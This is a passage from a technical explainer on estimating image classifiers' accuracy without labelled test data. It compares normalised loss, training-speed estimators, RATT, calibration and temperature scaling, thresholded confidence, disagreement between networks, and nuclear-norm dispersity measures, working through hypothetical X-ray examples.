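The losses are near 2.30 because normalisation shrinks the outputs almost to zero. In a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average output for the most likely class was 60.6 before normalisation and 0.027 afterwards. If the other nine outputs were zero, a correct prediction would have a loss of 2.279 and an incorrect one a loss of 2.305. Getting every image right instead of every image wrong would therefore lower a network's loss by less than 0.03. The networks trained on random labels have nearly equal normalised training and test losses, even though they classify all the training images correctly and new images only at chance.

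The high $R^2$ is still informative, although it covers a very narrow range. Together with the reported root mean squared error of 0.00005, it implies that the test losses in the main fit had a standard deviation of only about 0.003. Liao and colleagues say that these small differences are reproducible and far larger than rounding error. When outputs are close to zero, the loss on an example is approximately

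$$\ln 10 - (f_y - \bar{f}),$$

where $f_y$ is the true class's output and $\bar{f}$ the average output. So the line mostly relates the true class's average lead on training images to its average lead on test images. That is a sensible thing to measure, and it does separate networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, which raw training loss doesn't.

Normalised loss is not an estimate of accuracy, though, because accuracy depends on how many images have the true class scored highest, and the average lead does not determine that. Liao and colleagues found a roughly monotonic relation between normalised loss and test error, but they say they cannot prove that the network with the lower normalised loss has the lower error. The general bound from the start of this section doesn't help, because a loss of 2.28 divided by 0.69 gives a maximum error of over 300%.

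Each line also applies to only one architecture with one set of training settings. Liao and colleagues found lines for other architectures and datasets, but with different slopes, and fitting a slope requires labelled test data.

Later studies tested related measures on more varied networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, batch size and optimiser. They scored how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap, using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A well-known measure based on the norms of the layers had a $\tau$ of −0.54, meaning that networks with larger values tended to have smaller gaps, contrary to the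 theory behind the measure. The reciprocal of the unnormalised margin had a $\tau$ of 0.12, slightly better than chance.

Zhang and Louis found that such measures can change enormously when accuracy barely does. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and computed the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along all routes through the network. With small training sets, it was around 100,000 under gradient descent with momentum and around 0.1 under Adam at the same learning rate. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it to 100,000 or more. Dividing the path norm by the margin, which is similar to Liao and colleagues' approach, produced similarly large changes. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reported that each of 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least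 one setting.

### How fast the loss falls

Two networks that end at the same training loss may have reached it at different speeds. There is a good theoretical reason to expect speed to matter. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, start from the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to all the training labels before learning from any of them. The probability of the whole set is a product of one-step predictions:

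$$\log P(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_{i-1})$$

Each term scores a prediction for an example the model has not yet learned from, so the sum measures how well the model predicts unseen data over the course of training. Suppose model A gives three successive correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and model B gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their total losses are 1.02 and 1.56. Both models might fit all three examples perfectly by the end of training, but A needed fewer examples to predict the rest well.

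Lyle and colleagues proved that a sum of losses of this kind gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood for linear models and infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks, they had only preliminary evidence from a few small ones trained on FashionMNIST, where a lower sum of training losses went with a lower test loss. The theory also fits ordinary training less well after the first epoch, when the network starts repeating examples.

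Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, turned the idea into a practical tool. In architecture search, a program trains many candidate designs and tries to drop the poor ones early. Their estimator adds up the average training loss of each epoch so far:

$$\text{TSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell_{t,i},$$

where $\ell_{t,i}$ is the loss on the $i$-th batch of epoch $t$ and $B$ is the number of batches. A lower sum predicts a better architecture. They tested it on several families of architectures, allowing each estimator at most half of the full training time. Versions that gave more weight to recent epochs ranked the architectures by final test accuracy better than early validation accuracy did, and better than a sum of validation losses.

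Some candidates inherited weights from one large shared network and then trained for 100 more batches. For these, the Spearman correlation with final accuracy on one benchmark was 0.70 for summed training loss and 0.44 for validation accuracy. On a larger family of designs, both correlations were weak, at 0.30 and 0.11.

Jiang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Across their networks, the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a $\tau$ of −0.26 with the generalisation gap, so networks that took more steps tended to generalise better. The number of steps from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no relation to the gap ($\tau$ = −0.09).

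The breakdown by setting helps reconcile these results. $\tau$ was −0.86 when only dropout varied and −0.63 when only weight decay varied. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Both are meant to reduce overfitting but can also make the training data harder to fit, so it isn't surprising that slower training went with a smaller gap. When only depth varied, $\tau$ was +0.44, so faster networks generalised better, as Ru and colleagues would expect. They compared architectures under identical training settings, and say they did not test whether their estimator works when those settings differ.

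Ru and colleagues also compared networks after equal numbers of epochs, whereas Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of about 0.01. Jiang and colleagues did this because, after equal numbers of epochs, some networks had fitted the data further than others, and the loss itself could be very predictive of generalisation. One version of Ru and colleagues' estimator sums the training loss over only the last few epochs. It worked best with a window of one epoch, which makes it the average training loss over the latest epoch. So part of the apparent benefit of measuring speed may come from comparing training losses at the same early point, before they have all approached zero.

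A developer choosing among three X-ray architectures can use the training-loss estimator to discard weak candidates with little computation and without setting aside labelled images. It ranks the architectures but doesn't estimate their accuracy. But using it to decide whether to add dropout could give the wrong answer. Ru and colleagues warn that the estimator becomes less effective once the networks overfit, and suggest stopping 90% of the way to the epoch at which the first network in a sample overfits. They still regard validation accuracy at the end of training as the gold standard.

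### Adding random labels on purpose

*RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) uses random labels to bound a classifier's error on unseen data. The developer gives random labels to some unlabelled inputs from the source distribution, then trains the classifier on these together with the correctly labelled examples. If the classifier fits the correct labels well and the random ones badly, it must have learned something that carries over to new data.

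For a classifier with two classes, let $e$ be its error on the correctly labelled training examples and $r$ its error on the randomly labelled ones.

1. About half of the random labels are right by luck. The classifier's error on that half should be about $e$, because these are also correctly labelled training examples. Since $r$ is the average over the two halves, the error on the wrongly labelled half is about $2r - e$.
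2. Training on wrong labels pulls the classifier towards them. It should therefore disagree with them no more often than it would disagree with wrong labels on new inputs.
3. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong label means predicting the true class. The accuracy on new inputs is therefore at least about $2r - e$, and the error at most about $e + 1 - 2r$.

Each step requires an allowance for chance. With $n$ correctly labelled and $m$ randomly labelled examples, the full theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

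$$\text{error} \le e + 1 - 2r + \left(\sqrt{2}\,r + 2 + \frac{m}{2n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Suppose a manufacturer has 50,000 X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, and adds 10,000 with random labels. The trained classifier is wrong on 2% of the original X-rays and disagrees with 45% of the random labels, so $r = 0.45$. The main part of the bound is $0.02 + 1 - 2 \times 0.45$, or 12%. For 90% certainty, the allowance for chance is $2.74 \times 0.0192$, or 5.3 points. The error on new X-rays from the same source is then at most 17.3%, so accuracy is at least 82.7%. If the classifier had fitted all the random labels, $r$ would be zero and the bound would exceed 100%.

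The method therefore depends on the classifier not memorising the random labels, but a large network can memorise them if it trains for long enough. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so stopping early or using weight decay can keep $r$ high.

Step 2 is the weakest part for deep neural networks because Garg and colleagues had to assume it. They proved it for training that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the combined data, and proved a similar bound for linear models trained by gradient descent under a stability condition. The assumption seems reasonable, since it only requires networks to overfit wrong labels to some degree, and the bound held in all their experiments. For example, when a fine-tuned language model was tested on IMDb film reviews, its predicted accuracy was 79.8% and its true accuracy was 88.0%.

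With $k$ classes, the main part of the bound becomes $e + (k-1) - kr$. In a ten-class problem, a classifier that ignored the random labels would disagree with 90% of them. Each percentage point below that adds ten points to the bound on the error, so an $r$ of 88% puts the bound 20 points above $e$. In the table, "predicted" is the accuracy implied by the main part alone, and "clean training" is the best accuracy of the same network trained without the random labels.

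| Data and network | Predicted (%) | True (%) | Clean training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 93.1 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 48.4 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The predictions are in the right order, but the allowance for chance would subtract another 30.7 points from each. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the accuracy guaranteed with 90% probability is 45.7%. Adding random labels also lowered that network's accuracy by 3.4 points. The method needs a new training run, so it can't assess an existing classifier. The new hospital also couldn't put its own unlabelled X-rays in the random group, because step 1 requires both groups to come from the same distribution.

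### Test error from training data alone, since 2025

Lovig's method, decoupled descent, modifies training to keep the training error close to the test error. In ordinary gradient descent, each example moves the weights to improve the network's output on that same example, which makes the training error too low as an estimate of test error. In Lovig's theory, inputs have a squared length of about 1, so a step of size $\eta$ changes an example's output by about $\eta$ times that example's own gradient, in addition to the other examples' effects. Decoupled descent adds this amount back for every earlier step and makes a matching correction to the weights.

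Lovig proved that the difference between training and test error then tends to zero at every step if the inputs are drawn from a mixture of a fixed number of bell curves, even when the number of inputs per example grows in proportion to the number of examples. A developer could use the training error instead of a validation set to decide when to stop or which learning rate to use. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of hidden units, trained on all the examples at each step. In a test on real images, which used feature vectors from a larger network to tell cats from dogs, the two errors differed, but by less than with ordinary gradient descent.

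Zhang and Louis had more success with an error bound that ignores the final weights. The bound is based on a form of the marginal likelihood, here the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. It rose steadily as they corrupted more labels, and it correctly ranked MNIST as easiest, then FashionMNIST, then CIFAR-10. They compute it with an approximation that doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it can't reflect features learned during training. It would give the same value to all the networks that Liao and colleagues pretrained on different amounts of corrupted labels.

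## When does average confidence equal accuracy?

Average confidence, unlike training loss, depends on the images that the classifier receives, so one X-ray classifier can have a different value at every hospital. Wherever the classifier is calibrated, that value equals its accuracy. To prove this, let $C$ be the classifier's confidence on a random target image, and let $R$ be 1 if its prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

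$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy} &= \mathbb{E}[R] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(R = 1 \mid C)\bigr] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[C].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line averages the share of correct predictions at each confidence level over all the levels. The third line follows from calibration, which means that a share $p$ of the predictions with confidence $p$ are correct. The proof doesn't assume any particular kind of shift, but the classifier must be calibrated on the target data, not just the source data.

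The identity holds for the target distribution as a whole. In a folder of 5,000 images, average confidence and accuracy can differ slightly by chance. If the average confidence is 80%, the standard deviation of that difference is at most 0.6 percentage points.

A classifier can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct predictions from its wrong ones. For example, if it gives every image a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right, it is calibrated, and its average confidence equals its accuracy.

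### Errors that cancel

Average confidence can equal accuracy even when a classifier isn't calibrated at every level of confidence. Suppose a classifier makes half of its predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and makes the other half with confidence 0.6 and gets 70% right. It is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second, but its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%.

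Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{M}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $M$ predictions, with accuracy $a_b$ and average confidence $c_b$. In the example the ECE is 0.10. Without the absolute value bars, the sum would be accuracy minus average confidence, which is zero here. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can therefore never be larger than the ECE, but it can be much smaller.

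Relying on cancellation is risky because a shift can change the share of predictions at each confidence level. If 80% of the predictions at a new hospital have confidence 0.9, and predictions at each level are right as often as before, average confidence is 84% but accuracy is 78%.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as their classification error fell. They found that network size, normalisation and regularisation strongly affected calibration, but left the reason to future work.

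The effect of scale described in the previous section may be part of the explanation. In that example, doubling a classifier's scores lowered its training loss but left its accuracy on new examples at 90%. The doubling also raised its confidence on every example from 0.88, which is close to its accuracy, to 0.98.

Temperature scaling reverses this by dividing all the scores by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

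$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at $T = 1$, 0.51 at $T = 2$ and 0.87 at $T = 0.5$. Changing $T$ does not change which score is largest, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on a labelled validation set. For the classifier with doubled scores, that is $T = 1.82$, which lowers its confidence to exactly 0.90.

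Average confidence equals accuracy exactly in this example because all the margins have the same size. In general, the $T$ with the lowest cross-entropy leaves a small difference between the two, even on the validation set. A single temperature also can't fully correct a classifier that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

Some newer networks are instead underconfident on source data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent image networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which it compared with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. If it is underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence would be only about 77%, well below its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016.

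### Why calibration can be lost under a shift

A validation set from the source hospital can show only that the classifier is calibrated there. Under label shift, calibration can fail because the probability of each label for a given image changes, as in the earlier example with image types A and B. Calibration can also fail under covariate shift, even though these probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to both sharp and blurred X-rays, and is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones. If half the source images are sharp and half are blurred, the classifier is calibrated on the source data. At a hospital where every image is blurred, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 70%. The classifier in the A/B example avoided this problem because it output the exact source probability for each type of image.

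Real shifts usually make classifiers more overconfident. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early, large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under shift. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), they found that classifiers lost calibration even where accuracy partly held up. Temperature scaling worked on source data but often failed under even a moderate shift.

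Hekler and colleagues tested older and newer networks on 95 altered versions of ImageNet, made with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity increased, the ECE rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones, even though the newer networks' accuracy also fell. The newer networks had started out underconfident, and the shift partly offset this by raising their confidence relative to their accuracy.

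Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it can make calibration worse. At the two highest severity levels, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with a temperature fitted on source images than with no correction. The recent networks' advantage did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration got worse as accuracy fell. They attribute the better results on ImageNet to pretraining on vast amounts of similar data.

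Average confidence can be much higher than accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors from each of 16 networks, whose weights they kept fixed, to label satellite and aerial images. On clean images, the average accuracy was 84% and the ECE was mostly below 0.04. Under simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 34% at the third of five levels of severity and to 15% at the fifth, where the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Nearly all the classifiers became overconfident, increasingly so as the corruption got worse.

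Neither fitting temperatures on 400 clean images nor averaging five classifiers made up for this. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The classifiers' calibration ranking on clean images also barely predicted their ranking under cloud (Kendall's $\tau$ between the two was 0.07 at the third level).

Lehmann and colleagues suggest a reason. In networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the feature vectors changed relatively little under corruption, even though they lost just as much information about the class. When the feature vector hardly changes, the classifier's scores and confidence hardly change either. The evidence is correlational, and they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

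Results on more realistic shifts are somewhat more encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including chest X-rays from different scanners and patient populations. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both source and shifted data. Adding unrelated images (photographs of textures) when fitting the temperature also helped, and about one for every ten validation images worked well.

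This often made calibration on source data worse, which is hard to avoid if source and target need different temperatures, because the developer can choose only one. For averages of several networks, the texture images often made calibration worse on shifted data too. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that accuracy estimates for a target remain too optimistic when the calibration uses source data.

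### Three estimates from the same confidences

Suppose the developer has ten labelled validation images from the source hospital, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50. The classifier gets eight of them right. The new hospital has five unlabelled images, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55.

**Average confidence.** The estimate is the mean confidence on the target images:

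$$\hat{a}_{\text{AC}} = \bar{c}_t = \frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.55}{5} = 77\%$$

It does not use the validation images. It is correct if overconfidence and underconfidence cancel on the target data.

**Difference of confidences.** Guillory and colleagues start from the accuracy on source data, $a_s$, and subtract the fall in average confidence between source and target. The average confidence on the validation images, $\bar{c}_s$, is 82.4%, so

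$$\hat{a}_{\text{DoC}} = a_s - (\bar{c}_s - \bar{c}_t) = 80 - (82.4 - 77) = 74.6\%.$$

The same formula can be written as $\bar{c}_t - (\bar{c}_s - a_s)$, which is average confidence minus the overconfidence measured on source data, here 2.4 points. The classifier can therefore be miscalibrated, but its average confidence must exceed its accuracy by the same amount on both datasets. If a shift makes the classifier more overconfident, the estimate is too high.

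Guillory and colleagues also tried estimating how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence, instead of assuming that the two fall equally. They measured both drops on artificially altered images with known labels and fitted a straight line. If accuracy had typically fallen by three points for each point of confidence, the estimate here would be $80 - 3 \times 5.4$, or 63.8%. This assumes that the same line holds for the new hospital.

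**Average thresholded confidence (ATC).** As explained earlier, Garg and colleagues match a threshold $t$ to the accuracy on the validation images, then take the share of target images that reach it:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge t]$$

Two of the ten validation predictions are wrong, so the threshold $t$ must have two validation confidences below it, and it can be 0.70. Three of the five target images have confidences above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

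ATC's estimate is much lower because it counts each image as either right or wrong. The two images with confidences of 0.65 and 0.55 add 1.20 right answers to the count used for average confidence, but none to the count used for ATC. The share of images below the threshold has doubled from 20% to 40%, which doubles ATC's estimate of the error, while average confidence has fallen by only 5.4 points.

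The confidences alone can't show which estimate is best. If the classifier gets three of the five images right, ATC is exactly correct. If it gets four right, average confidence is off by 3 points, the difference of confidences by 5.4, and ATC by 20.

With so few images, ATC also depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.75 fits the validation data, but choosing 0.62 would put the fourth target image above the threshold and raise the estimate to 80%. With 2,000 validation images, neighbouring confidences are usually very close, so the choice matters much less.

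ATC doesn't need to identify the wrong predictions correctly. If the classifier's two validation mistakes had confidences of 0.90 and 0.50, one wrong prediction would be above the threshold and one right prediction, with confidence 0.60, would be below it. The two misplacements cancel. In general,

$$\hat{a}_{\text{ATC}} - \text{accuracy} = P(C \ge t,\ \text{wrong}) - P(C < t,\ \text{right}).$$

The choice of threshold makes the right-hand side zero on the validation data. ATC assumes that it is still zero on the target data.

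This requirement is different from calibration. Squaring every confidence would change the average confidence, but the threshold would move with the confidences, so ATC's estimate would stay the same. For the same reason, temperature scaling doesn't affect ATC when there are only two classes. With more classes, it can change which of two images has the higher confidence, and so change the estimate.

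Garg and colleagues also use negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, in place of confidence. Negative entropy also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. With two classes, it ranks the images in the same order as confidence, so the estimate is identical.

### A model in which the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues analysed ATC in a simple model with two classes and two features. One feature always indicates the true class. The other is spurious, meaning it often occurs with a class but does not determine it. Earlier work showed that a classifier trained on a limited number of examples tends to rely on both features.

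To put invented numbers on the model, let the first feature $x_1$ be the strength of a shadow on the lung. It is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 for ill patients and between −1.1 and −0.1 for healthy ones. The spurious feature $x_2$ is 1 if the film carries an emergency-ward stamp and −1 if it doesn't. At the source hospital, the stamp matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients, meaning that the patient is ill and has a stamp or is healthy and has none. The classifier computes

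$$s = 10x_1 + 4x_2,$$

predicts illness if $s$ is positive, and has confidence $1/(1+e^{-|s|})$.

When the stamp matches the diagnosis, the classifier is always right, and $|s|$ is between 5 and 15. When it does not match, the two features have opposite effects on $s$. For an ill patient without a stamp, $s$ is spread evenly between −3 and 7, and the classifier is wrong when $s$ is negative, which is 30% of the time. For a healthy patient with a stamp, the signs are reversed and the error rate is the same. The stamp and diagnosis disagree for 10% of source patients, so the source error is 30% of 10%, or 3%.

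ATC needs a threshold with 3% of the source images below it. That threshold is $|s| = 1.5$, or a confidence of 0.82, because 30% of the patients with a mismatched stamp have scores between −1.5 and 1.5. Half of the images below the threshold are classified correctly, and they balance the misclassified images above it, which have scores between −3 and −1.5.

Now suppose the stamp matches the diagnosis for only half of the patients at the new hospital. The error rises to 30% of 50%, or 15%. The share of images below the threshold also rises to 15%, because the scores within each group have not changed, so ATC's estimate is exactly right. Garg and colleagues proved that, with enough validation data, ATC works however often the spurious feature matches the class in the target data, as long as the classifier gives positive weight to the predictive feature.

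ATC can fail if the predictive feature changes as well. Suppose shadows at the new hospital are fainter and $x_1$ never exceeds 0.5 in size. For ill patients without a stamp, $s$ is now between −3 and 1, so the classifier is wrong on 75% of them, but only 62.5% are below the threshold. There are no longer enough right answers below the threshold to balance the wrong ones above it. (A milder change, with a maximum of 0.55 or more, would leave the estimate exact.)

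The table gives accuracies in per cent for the same classifier.

| | True accuracy | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospital, stamp matches for 90% | 97.0 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| New hospital, stamp matches for 50% | 85.0 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| New hospital, 50% and fainter shadows | 62.5 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 68.8 |

Average confidence does badly because the classifier is much more overconfident on patients with a mismatched stamp. Subtracting the source hospital's 1.6 points of overconfidence doesn't help much when there are five times as many of these patients. ATC is the most accurate of the three even where it fails. It was also usually the most accurate in Garg and colleagues' tests on real data, but its errors there were much larger when the target contained subgroups absent from training.

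The model is favourable to ATC because the shift changes only the sizes of the two groups. An older scanner could change the scores within both groups, and the developer couldn't tell from unlabelled images whether the mistakes still balanced.

### Disagreement between two networks

A developer who can train a second network has another way to estimate error without test labels. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. They measured how often the two networks predicted different classes for unlabelled images. This disagreement rate was close to the test error.

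In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. These rates are surprisingly close, because two networks that each have an error of 30% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of the images.

The explanation again involves calibration, but of a set of networks produced by training the same network very many times. For some images, a share $q$ of the networks predict class 0 and the rest predict class 1. The set is calibrated if a share $q$ of those images belong to class 0.

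1. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image if one predicts 0 and the other 1. The probability of this is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
2. A randomly chosen network is wrong if the image belongs to class 0 and the network predicts 1, or the reverse. By calibration, the probability of this is also $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.

For $q = 0.9$, both are 18%. They are equal for every $q$, so the average disagreement over all the images equals the average error. In effect, the second network's predictions stand in for the true labels. Jiang and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of classes, and showed that disagreement and error differ by no more than a form of calibration error. Their theorem is about averages over many training runs, and they could not fully explain why disagreement between just two networks is usually so close to the networks' error.

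Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular because the set of networks has to be calibrated on the target data, and checking that requires target labels. They also found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on source data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues accept that without prior knowledge of calibration, a developer would need the labelled test data that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

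Jiang and colleagues tested distribution shift on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error in all but three combinations of source and target, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. The method could fail in the stamp example if both networks had learned to rely on the stamp in the same way. They would then make the same mistakes and never disagree, so the estimated error would be zero.

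## Does the spread of predictions across classes add information?

Suppose the X-rays from the new hospital are so dark that the classifier labels all 5,000 of them normal, each with a confidence of 1. Average confidence and ATC then both give an estimated accuracy of 100%. If normal lungs, pneumonia and other diseases are equally common in the folder, the true accuracy is 33%. The problem is visible in the predicted classes, because two of the three never occur, but not in the confidences.

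Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, use the word dispersity for how evenly a classifier spreads its predictions over the classes. One measure of it is the entropy of the predicted shares,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j \ln h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the share of images that the classifier assigns to class $j$. The entropy is zero if every image goes into one class, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if all $K$ classes get the same number.

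Low dispersity limits accuracy when the true classes are balanced. The classifier can't be right about more images of class $j$ than it assigns to that class, or than the folder contains. If $\pi_j$ is the true share of class $j$, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_{j=1}^{K} \min(h_j, \pi_j).$$

If a folder has equal numbers of images from three classes, a classifier that labels 80% of them normal and puts 10% in each of the other two classes can be right on at most 33.3 + 10 + 10, or 53.3%, of the images. High dispersity does not guarantee high accuracy, however, since random guessing also spreads predictions evenly.

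Deng and colleagues suggest that the feature vectors of unfamiliar images often gather in a few clusters, which makes the classifier predict a few classes too often. They ran four ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. For all four, dispersity (how evenly predictions are spread across classes) and accuracy had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 across the versions.

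### The nuclear norm of the prediction matrix

Deng and colleagues combine dispersity with confidence by using the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix $P$. This is the sum of its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $P^\top P$. Only one singular value is above zero if all the rows of $P$ are identical, and more are above zero if the rows point in different directions.

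With four examples and two classes, suppose every row is (1, 0). Then

$$P^\top P = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the singular values are 2 and 0, and the nuclear norm is 2. If two rows are (1, 0) and two are (0, 1), the matrix $P^\top P$ has 2 in both diagonal places. The singular values are both $\sqrt{2}$, and the nuclear norm is about 2.83. Average confidence is 1 in both cases.

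The nuclear norm grows with the number of images $M$, so Deng and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value, $\sqrt{\min(M,K)\,M}$, which is 2.83 here.

| Rows of the prediction matrix | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Two of (1, 0), two of (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Two of (0.9, 0.1), two of (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 2.55 | 0.90 |
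| Four of (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

The normalised score is not an estimate of accuracy. If the classifier in the second row had swapped the two classes, it would be wrong on every example and still score 1.

### Evidence from one classifier on many datasets

Deng and colleagues tested the nuclear norm on twelve classifiers: six for ImageNet, three for CIFAR-10 and three for CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Each classifier had 95 corrupted test sets. On ImageNet, the average $R^2$ with accuracy was 0.979 for the nuclear norm, 0.924 for ATC and 0.911 for average confidence. The difference was much larger on the birds, where the figures were 0.989, 0.727 and 0.677. (They stretched both scales near 0 and 1 before fitting the lines.)

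Rank correlations differed less. On ImageNet, they were 0.989 for the nuclear norm and 0.975 for average confidence, so both scores ranked the test sets in nearly the correct order of accuracy. The nuclear norm's main advantage there was a more linear relation with accuracy, which matters when converting the score into an accuracy estimate.

They also compared two scores that differ only in whether they include dispersity. Average negative entropy measures only how certain the individual predictions are. Mutual information adds the entropy of the average prediction, which measures dispersity. This addition raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.968 to 0.982 on ImageNet, from 0.988 to 0.994 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.885 to 0.995 on the birds. Dispersity therefore added information, though not much where confidence already ranked the test sets well.

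In 2025 Deng and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve scores. They added vision-language models, which classify images by matching them to written class names, and ImageNet-3D, a set of corruptions such as fog and motion blur that account for scene depth. They also ranked different models on the same dataset, using 180 trained classifiers and 90 vision-language models for ImageNet and 65 networks for CIFAR-10. A third group of tasks covered tumour slides, wildlife photographs and images in different artistic styles.

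The first four rows of the table are averages of their results over classifiers, and the last three are averages over datasets. "Class entropy" is the entropy of the average prediction, a score that uses only dispersity.

| Task | Measure | Average confidence | ATC | Class entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, CIFAR-10 | $R^2$ | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| One model, birds | $R^2$ | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
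| One model, ImageNet-C | $R^2$ | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| One model, ImageNet-3D | $R^2$ | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ranking models, ImageNet | Spearman | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Ranking models, CIFAR-10 | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Ranking models, third group | Spearman | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The nuclear norm is the most consistent of the four, but ATC beats it in two rows and on several individual datasets. On CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with downsized ImageNet images, the rank correlation was 0.95 for ATC and 0.73 for the nuclear norm. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise added, it was 0.22 for ATC and 0.94 for the nuclear norm.

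Dispersity alone sometimes ranked models backwards. Class entropy had a correlation with accuracy of −0.55 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a strong classifier got them wrong, and −0.42 on the wildlife photographs, where some species are much more common than others.

Part of the nuclear norm's lead may depend on how researchers compute the competing scores. For the ConvNeXt network on ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm had an $R^2$ of 0.967 in both the 2023 and 2025 studies, but average confidence had 0.894 in the first and 0.543 in the second. Softmax temperature might explain the difference, since the 2023 study found that 0.4 helped every method and used it throughout.

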